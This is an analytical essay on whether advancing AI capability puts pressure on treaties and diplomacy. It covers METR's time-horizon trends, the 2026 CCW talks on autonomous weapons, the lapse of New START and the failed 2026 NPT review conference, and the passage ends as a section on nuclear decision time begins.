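# Whether rising AI capability puts pressure on treaties and diplomacy, and which institutions could absorb it

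## What pressure on a treaty is, and how it could rise with AI capability

Treaties are written agreements in which states accept obligations to one another. Governments have used them to ban or limit weapons, protect the ozone layer and let inspectors into nuclear plants. Governments also run a large number of standing bodies, many of them attached to the United Nations, where diplomats negotiate new agreements and maintain old ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes the things that older agreements regulate, such as weapons, pathogens and computer networks, and many governments, scientists and company executives also want new agreements about AI itself.

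Demand for rules may rise as AI systems improve, but it also rises after wars, elections and accidents, and a treaty can lose members for reasons unrelated to AI. Separating these causes takes some knowledge of how states make rules, and a definition of pressure that someone could check against events.

### How states make a rule

A treaty usually starts with a mandate, in which the members of an existing body agree to open talks and set what the talks may cover. States often first send a subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, a body of state delegates who study a question or draft rules on it, and the group's mandate may be narrow enough to let it discuss but not negotiate. Many disarmament bodies also work by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. The current Geneva talks on autonomous weapons follow this rule.

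When delegates have settled a text, they adopt it. South Africa's foreign ministry defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish a treaty's form and content. Adoption does not bind any state, and signature usually binds a state to very little. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature subject to ratification expresses a state's willingness to continue the process and obliges it only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

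A state binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Some states call this acceptance or approval, and a state that missed the signing can accede later. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, treats all of these as having the same legal effect. How long the treaty then takes to enter into force depends on a threshold in its text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, needed 43 ratifications, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons, needed 65. After entry into force, the parties to each treaty meet roughly every five years in a review conference, where they can interpret the treaty and agree on further steps. Changing the text requires an amendment, which must also be ratified.

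States have quicker tools than treaties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists declarations and memoranda of understanding beside treaties, conventions and protocols, and a document's name does not determine whether it is legally binding. A legally binding instrument obliges the states that ratify it. States can agree on a voluntary norm, such as a declaration of principles, within weeks and without ratification, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. Coordinated national controls fall between the two. Several governments agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each then writes the list into its own export controls, the rules that require a licence to send goods, software or knowledge abroad. Companies in those countries face penalties for breaking the rules, but the governments have few obligations to one another, and countries outside the group have no say.

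### Pressure and absorption

Pressure here means demand on treaties and diplomatic bodies to make, update, check or enforce rules. Its signs are calls for new rules, existing rules that are out of date or that states have broken, emergency meetings, and withdrawals from treaties. A withdrawal is stronger evidence of pressure than a call for a new treaty, because a government that leaves a treaty damages its reputation and often its security, while a minister can call for one in a speech without risking either. A lack of calls for a rule does not necessarily mean that pressure is low, since delegations may stop asking when they expect a veto.

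An institution absorbs pressure when it turns the demand into decisions that change what states or companies do. The decisions must come before the thing they regulate has changed into something else. An inspection that takes place counts, as does a revised list that customs officers apply, but a conference that only calls for further meetings does not.

An institution can face a surge of pressure, and absorb it, without any rise in technological capability. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. On 26 September the IAEA's member states adopted a convention that obliges parties to give early notice of a nuclear accident, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. Reactor technology barely changed in that time.

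### Negotiation against a doubling time

The simplest way for AI to strain a treaty is to advance faster than negotiators can write it. How much faster depends on when one starts counting. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was signed nine months after formal talks opened. But chemists had published their warning in 1974, and states had already spent years working on a framework convention, which they adopted in 1985. A reasonable starting point for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the first American draft, and for the Chemical Weapons Convention it is the full negotiating mandate of 1984, although a working group had met since 1980.

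The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each model on every task six times, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people.

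METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the doubling time is d and a negotiation lasts t, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during the negotiation. Over two years, the trend since 2023 gives a factor of 2^(730/131), or about 48. METR's confidence interval for that doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 23 to 113. The trend since 2019 gives a factor of 13, and the trend since 2024 gives about 295.

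The table sets the 131-day figure against the three treaties. Its last two columns count the doublings that would fit into each period.

| Treaty | Talks opened | Opened for signature | In force | Doublings by signature | Doublings by entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
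| Chemical Weapons Convention | early 1984 | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 25 | about 37 |

Eight doublings are a factor of 256. Twenty-five are a factor of more than 30 million, which is too large to be a meaningful estimate of task length, so the trend can't be extrapolated across a negotiation that long. Even a two-year projection is doubtful. METR put the task length for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at 320 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, two years would multiply that by 48, to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. But METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. At the same rate, a model would pass 16 hours after about seven months, and the rest of the two-year projection would be beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

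Statisticians and critics have found other weaknesses in the time horizons, though the doubling time holds up well. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for a model than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

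A larger doubt is that METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and security problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on research work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one observed at Google. METR's update of 20 November 2026, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, adds to this doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities still grow exponentially while judgment lags. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

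The doubling time may not stay constant. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to study whether AI was speeding up AI research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main benchmark index gave 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year. The index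 is a different measure from the time horizon, so one cannot simply halve the 131-day doubling time. Still, a negotiator who assumes a constant pace is more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

The arithmetic supports only the claim that, on well-defined technical work, the models at the end of a two-year negotiation will differ greatly from those at the start. Whether that hurts the treaty depends on what the treaty regulates. A limit defined by what today's models can do might be outdated before the first ratification, but a promise that a human will make a certain decision still applies when models improve.

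### Where else a rule could give way

Definitions are another weak point. A treaty has to define what it covers, and negotiators prefer things they can count. Draft AI agreements often use compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, but a compute threshold becomes outdated as developers get more out of each chip. The Montreal Protocol was written with a similar problem in mind. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a decision that binds every party without fresh ratification, though adding a new chemical takes an amendment. AI will therefore put the most pressure on definitions in treaties that have no such way to update them.

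Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, may also get harder. Nuclear inspectors count material that is scarce, heavy and radioactive, whereas a trained model is a file, and the chips that run a medical model can also run a military one. To certify that a model stays under a capability limit, inspectors would also have to measure what it can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes those capabilities as harder and harder to measure. This is partly because one evaluation takes METR at least a week or two, and only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite had measured human times.

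As capability spreads, a treaty can also need both more members and more policing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could work with a few dozen members at first because few countries could enrich uranium. If a dangerous ability needs only a downloaded model and ordinary hardware, a treaty has to cover many more governments, and those governments have to police private groups that no diplomat represents.

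Treaties bind states, but companies build the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and governments learn much of what they know from those companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the US administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. METR's visit to Anthropic was probably as close as outsiders have come to an inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. A treaty inspector would face the same commercial secrecy as well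 as a foreign government's interests, and would need legal powers that METR did not have.

The last strain on a treaty is the gain a state can make by breaking it while others comply. Suppose a state gains G if it breaks a rule unnoticed and loses L if the others catch it, because they retaliate or the rule collapses. If they catch it with probability p, the state expects to gain from cheating when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or when p is less than G/(G + L). If G equals L, inspectors deter cheating by catching more than half of it. If G is four times L, they have to catch more than four fifths. Rising capability could increase G through military or economic advantage and lower p by making checks harder, and both changes make cheating more attractive. Real governments do not calculate this precisely, and some keep rules out of habit or because the law requires it. But the model shows why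 the same advance can increase the demand for a rule and make the rule less likely to hold.

### What works the other way

Fear also affects this formula. If governments come to believe that an unregulated technology could hurt them badly, they have more to lose if the rule collapses and can resist a greater temptation to break it. The ozone talks are the usual example. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole. AI differs because nobody can offer a substitute for a frontier model, whereas a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could sell substitutes, so giving them up cost little.

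AI can also help diplomats. Software can compare drafts in six languages, track what a hundred delegations have said about a clause, and search satellite images or trade records for signs of a breach. METR's contrast between checkable tasks and judgment suggests that AI would help first with tasks that have a right answer, such as matching a declaration against shipping data. But treaties usually stall on questions of judgment, such as which concession a rival's parliament will accept, and faster drafting saves little time if a delegation has instructions to refuse.

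### Four expectations, and how cases can separate them

Scholars of international politics would expect different results from this pressure. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states build institutions because these make bargaining easier and provide reliable information about what other states are doing. Applied to AI, his reasoning suggests that pressure eventually forces agreement, because a common institution becomes more valuable to states as they share more problems. If that is right, governments would adopt binding agreements after advances in AI capability and cite those advances as their reason. But Keohane was writing about trade, money and oil among rich market economies, and arms control between rivals is a harder test of his argument.

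John Mearsheimer took nearly the opposite view in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994). He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, and that states that fear one another care about who gains more. Robert Jervis had earlier described the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another into arming. He thought it was worst where nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a description that fits general-purpose AI well. On this view, pressure turns into rivalry, and we should see refusals, secrecy and withdrawals after each advance.

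A third group expects governments to act, but outside the large treaty bodies. In 2009, Moisés Naím argued for "minilateralism", which means involving the smallest number of countries that can make a difference to the problem. Two can be enough, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. If Naím's reasoning holds for AI, licensing rules and two-country deals should multiply while conferences with 190 members stall.

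Students of public policy would expect demand for AI rules to come in bursts after incidents and elections, with little relation to benchmark scores. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described how proposals go unadopted for years until a crisis or a change of government opens a window for them. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) traced how sudden harmful events affect political agendas. Both books deal mainly with the United States, but Chernobyl fits the pattern they describe.

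These views can each be right about a different treaty, so each treaty needs its own evidence. Timing alone is weak evidence, because AI has improved continuously since 2023 and any diplomatic event since then follows some advance. It helps only when the event can be tied to something specific, such as a demonstrated ability that a delegation had not worried about before. The reasons governments give are better evidence, but they need some discounting because governments may cite AI when it is fashionable or when they want to hide other motives. A formal notice of withdrawal, or a vote that is politically damaging at home, deserves more weight than a speech.

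Treaties that weakened for reasons unrelated to AI serve as a control. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the military threat from Russia. Treaty withdrawals and AI model releases both rose that year, but the correlation doesn't show that AI caused the withdrawals. If AI-related treaties are losing support at the same rate and over the same disputes as the mine ban, rising AI capability is probably not the main cause.

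Incidents are the hardest to classify because capability can produce them. When an AI-assisted attack leads to an emergency meeting, the meeting fits both Birkland's account and Keohane's. One test is whether a weaker system, or a person with ordinary tools, could have done the same damage. If so, the meeting is evidence of pressure from politics and accident, even if the delegates often mention AI.

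## Autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other military use of AI, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its main text is largely procedural, and the restrictions are in five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from wars. Supporters of a binding rule on autonomous weapons want to add a sixth protocol.

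The laser protocol of 1995 is an encouraging precedent for regulating autonomous weapons, because states agreed to it before armies had fielded the weapon widely. But the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. States did add a protocol on explosive remnants in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing up after the fighting.

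The consensus rule explains much of this record. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block even a meeting's agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

### From the first mandate to an agreed text

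In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Some navies already had air defences that could fire without an operator choosing each target, but the campaigners who had asked for the talks were mainly worried about weapons that did not yet exist. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Fifth Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

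The group of experts received a more ambitious mandate only in 2023. It was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft the contents of a treaty without deciding whether the result would be one. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. He later told the parties that the group had met formally for 30 days in three years.

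Support for moving to negotiations grew quickly near the end of the mandate. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number of states ready to negotiate on the text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among these states.

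The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records how the states assessed it a week later. In den Bosch called the result monumental, and the American delegate was proud of it. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing the Washington Post, identifies the countries responsible as the United States and Russia. France said the report still lacked several elements, including legal reviews of weapons that armies modify after approval and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. The American delegate also said the group had run out of time on reviews of modified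 systems.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026, but Russia blocked its agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the European Union. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to stop the whole slot if any party complained that a speaker was being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto". Løvold reports that two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants, had ended the week before without adopting their agendas because of the same demand.

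The autonomous weapons talks went ahead behind closed doors, but the conference never completed its main task, a full review of the convention. The obstacle was unrelated to AI and disrupted the meetings on mines more than the talks on autonomous weapons.

States arrived with different aims. The United States wanted a five-year process towards a non-binding text. Russia wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of negotiation in 2027, nearly as many as the expert group had held in three years, with a draft protocol by the end. France, Germany and Italy were among the 50 states that had called for a strict negotiating mandate, but the United Kingdom did not back the Irish statement. Switzerland was open to combining binding and political commitments.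 Peru has long supported a ban, but its ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject and had promised to run it impartially. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted binding rules and, on the third day, appealed to governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control when force is used.

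A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account available of what followed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening every operative part of the draft was in square brackets, which mark disputed words. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight the majority settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" instead of a protocol, and at about two in the morning for one that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

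On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide the instrument's legal form. According to the legal news service Jurist, the group is to recommend at the end of the mandate whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The verb "elaborate" matters less than the argument over it suggests. The UN General Assembly also used it in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN Convention against Cybercrime, a binding treaty, although that mandate named a convention as the goal and the Geneva one names only an instrument. Since the 2023 mandate, the group's task has grown from drafting elements to drafting a whole text. The Swiss foreign ministry therefore had some grounds for calling this a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks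 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Still, after thirteen years the CCW has not absorbed the demand, since no state has to change anything before 2028 and any party can refuse the result even then.

It is harder to say how much the United States contributed to this. In September its delegate had seemed unconcerned about the wording of a new mandate, asking mainly for more sessions and for subgroups on legal and technical issues. Russia's objection was enough to block a negotiating mandate, so the United States never had to show whether it would have blocked one alone.

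### What the states disagree about

Jurist cites a UN definition under which an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attack any radar of a certain type. The drone is autonomous under the UN definition because it selects the particular radar itself. A definition that China proposed in 2018 would also require the weapon to be impossible to stop after launch and able to learn by itself, which would exclude almost every weapon in service.

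The American delegate called the characterisation in the September report flexible, and the Italian delegate found it broad enough to refine later. The delegates therefore agreed partly by leaving hard cases open. But the general approach should remain useful as AI improves, because it depends on what a person does rather than on how capable the machine is.

All the main powers accept that humans must keep some control, but they disagree about how specific a rule should be. Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted to ban weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. The agreed elements require control and human judgment. Italy's delegate described these as exercised "directly or indirectly", and indirect control could include decisions that engineers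 and commanders make long before an attack. Russia would let each state decide on the forms and methods of control. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying control. This gap is serious because armies may not change what they do if each interprets the requirement for itself.

States disagree most deeply over whether existing humanitarian law is enough. It already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Russia argues that these duties apply fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody has made a convincing case for restricting such weapons in advance, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A machine does not panic or fire in revenge, and if it proves more accurate than a frightened soldier, an early ban would lead to more deaths.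 The United States adds that the states with the technology are still learning how the law applies to it, and that sharing national practices would build confidence and inform a later text.

The majority replies that the laws of war assume a person is making the judgment. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on who is near the target at the moment of the strike, and the law does not state how far in advance a commander may make that judgment. If the weapon does something nobody foresaw, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Austria also warned that many different national interpretations would undermine the law.

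Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons, but how it applies is unclear, and the American delegation itself asked for more time to work that out. The blinding laser protocol also weakens the claim that general principles are sufficient, because states decided they needed a specific rule even though the ban on unnecessary suffering was already in force. But the majority has not shown that a binding text would be any clearer than the one it has just agreed to, if the same states must approve every word.

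Delegates have cited rapid technological change in arguing both for faster action and for further deliberation. Austria's delegate said that rapid advances "leave us no more time to dwell". India's delegate also cited them and asked for a mandate with enough time to continue deliberating.

### Votes and battlefield use

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The resolutions received 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026.

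Battlefield use clearly grew over roughly the same period, while the vote stayed almost flat. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, although it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets. In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a strong reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight. Some Ukrainian developers reported autonomous attacks in 2023, and by 2025 both sides were using drones that could stay on a target after losing contact with the pilot. Governments do not publish counts of such strikes, so a year-by-year comparison can only be rough.

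This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because support was already close to its ceiling in 2023 and the resolutions asked for more over time. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General. The second set up consultations in New York, where the chair of the Geneva group, Robert in den Bosch, gave a briefing (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The clearest change was in which states opposed the texts. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, and the change of government explains this better than any change in the weapons.

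At the review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its total was much lower than the 163 votes for the General Assembly resolution in New York, but voting for a resolution is easier and does not commit a state to a treaty. The General Assembly also has more members, 193 compared with the CCW's 128 parties, so the gap is smaller in percentage terms. The 163 votes are 84% of the UN's members, and 98 states would be 77% of the CCW's parties if all of them belong to it.

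The number of states ready to negotiate is a better measure of demand, and it rose sharply, from 42 in September 2025 to 98 fourteen months later. Deployment may have made states more willing to negotiate, but it can't explain why about 30 of them joined in one week of March 2026, when they had a nearly finished text and a mandate about to expire. The first demand for rules, in 2013, predated most of the weapons. In this case, fear of future capability started the process, and states timed their actions to the diplomatic calendar.

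### Summits and voluntary declarations

Governments that doubted the Geneva talks would produce an agreement have also tried voluntary commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead.

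The United States had launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody checks whether they comply. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

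A declaration like this can spread good practice among allies, and it took months to agree, whereas the CCW took years. But the falling number of signatures at REAIM shows that states remain rivals even without legal obligations. A non-binding commitment can also be dropped after an election, as the American refusal in A Coruña suggests. Trump and Xi Jinping have since discussed human involvement in military decisions in direct talks.

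### Leaving the forum

Before the review conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW, like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. States had discussed both weapons in the CCW without agreeing on a ban. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to sign a mine ban by the end of the following year, and 122 signed in December 1997. Norway began similar talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted a convention banning them in May 2008.

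Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the cluster munition convention have destroyed all the stocks they declared. The treaties have less effect on states that haven't joined. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and used almost none for decades, but it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved a transfer of mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. The five European states that moved to leave the mine ban in 2025 were reacting to the threat from Russia, so the absence of large military powers eventually weakened the treaty among its members too.

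Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. An army can count its mines and destroy them in front of witnesses, but autonomy is often a software setting on a drone that a pilot can also fly. Inspectors could not easily tell from the outside which mode a drone had used. A treaty might still affect exports and investment. It could also affect the United States indirectly if NATO members joined, because they would have to decide which American systems they could operate alongside.

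Another possibility is the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt a treaty. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets parties propose new protocols, although the consensus practice would probably apply there too.

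In den Bosch saw a risk that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026. If they started now and took fourteen months, as the mine ban did, they would have a text in January 2028, before the expert group's mandate ends. But it is unclear how many countries would join. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea and India objected to splitting them between forums. A state's inclusion in the campaign's count of 98 therefore does not mean it is likely to join.

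## Nuclear arms treaties and AI in nuclear command

States have not yet agreed on a binding rule for autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia had a binding treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, verified by inspectors, but they let it lapse in February 2026. Like the mine ban, that treaty weakened for reasons that have little to do with AI. Governments now also want rules for AI in nuclear command, at a time when the older rules are at their weakest.

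### The end of New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) in April 2010. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each country to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more, and the treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage.

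Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened its front section and showed them the covered warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other when one moved.

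American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 inspections under New START before the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data. For the treaty's last three years, neither side could inspect whether the other was keeping to those limits.

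Putin offered to respect the limits for another year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump turned this down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations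 had started by December.

Each country can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer than they could, so either government could add hundreds of warheads without building new missiles.

### Why it lapsed

The war in Ukraine did the most direct damage to New START. When Putin suspended the treaty, he accused Western governments of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack the bomber bases that American inspectors would visit. The reasons he gave had no connection with AI, although he spoke less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

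China's build-up explains much of the American reluctance to renew limits that covered only the United States and Russia. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 in 2024. Beijing rejects a three-way cap and argues that the United States and Russia, which each keep roughly 4,000 warheads for military use, should cut first. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that at a conference in April 2026, China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, described the American proposal for multilateral talks as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said that China had no interest in it.

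The dispute over missile defence is decades old. A country with good interceptors might strike first and rely on them to stop the few enemy missiles that survived, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Trump's plan for a much larger shield, the Golden Dome, revived Russian and Chinese objections in 2025. AI could matter because software that tells warheads from decoys would make interceptors more effective. But Russia raised the same objections two decades ago, when the software was far weaker.

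None of these causes depends on AI, and New START would probably have ended in much the same way without it.

### The 2026 review conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted better, with 191 parties and no expiry date. Its four-week review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. It was the third consecutive review conference to fail, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

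The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the text from 13 pages to eight over five drafts, then decided not to put it forward because he saw no consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The two previous conferences also failed over issues other than AI. In 2015 the United States blocked a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

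Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious talk of disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball say the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the drafts.

AI did come up in the negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to reducing the risk of interference with command systems. The fourth revision dropped both and kept only a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. So even if Iran and the United States had resolved their dispute, the conference would have adopted no definite language on AI.

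### Less time to decide

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after being struck. Advances in AI could weaken that belief or lead a government to mistakenly conclude that an attack had begun.

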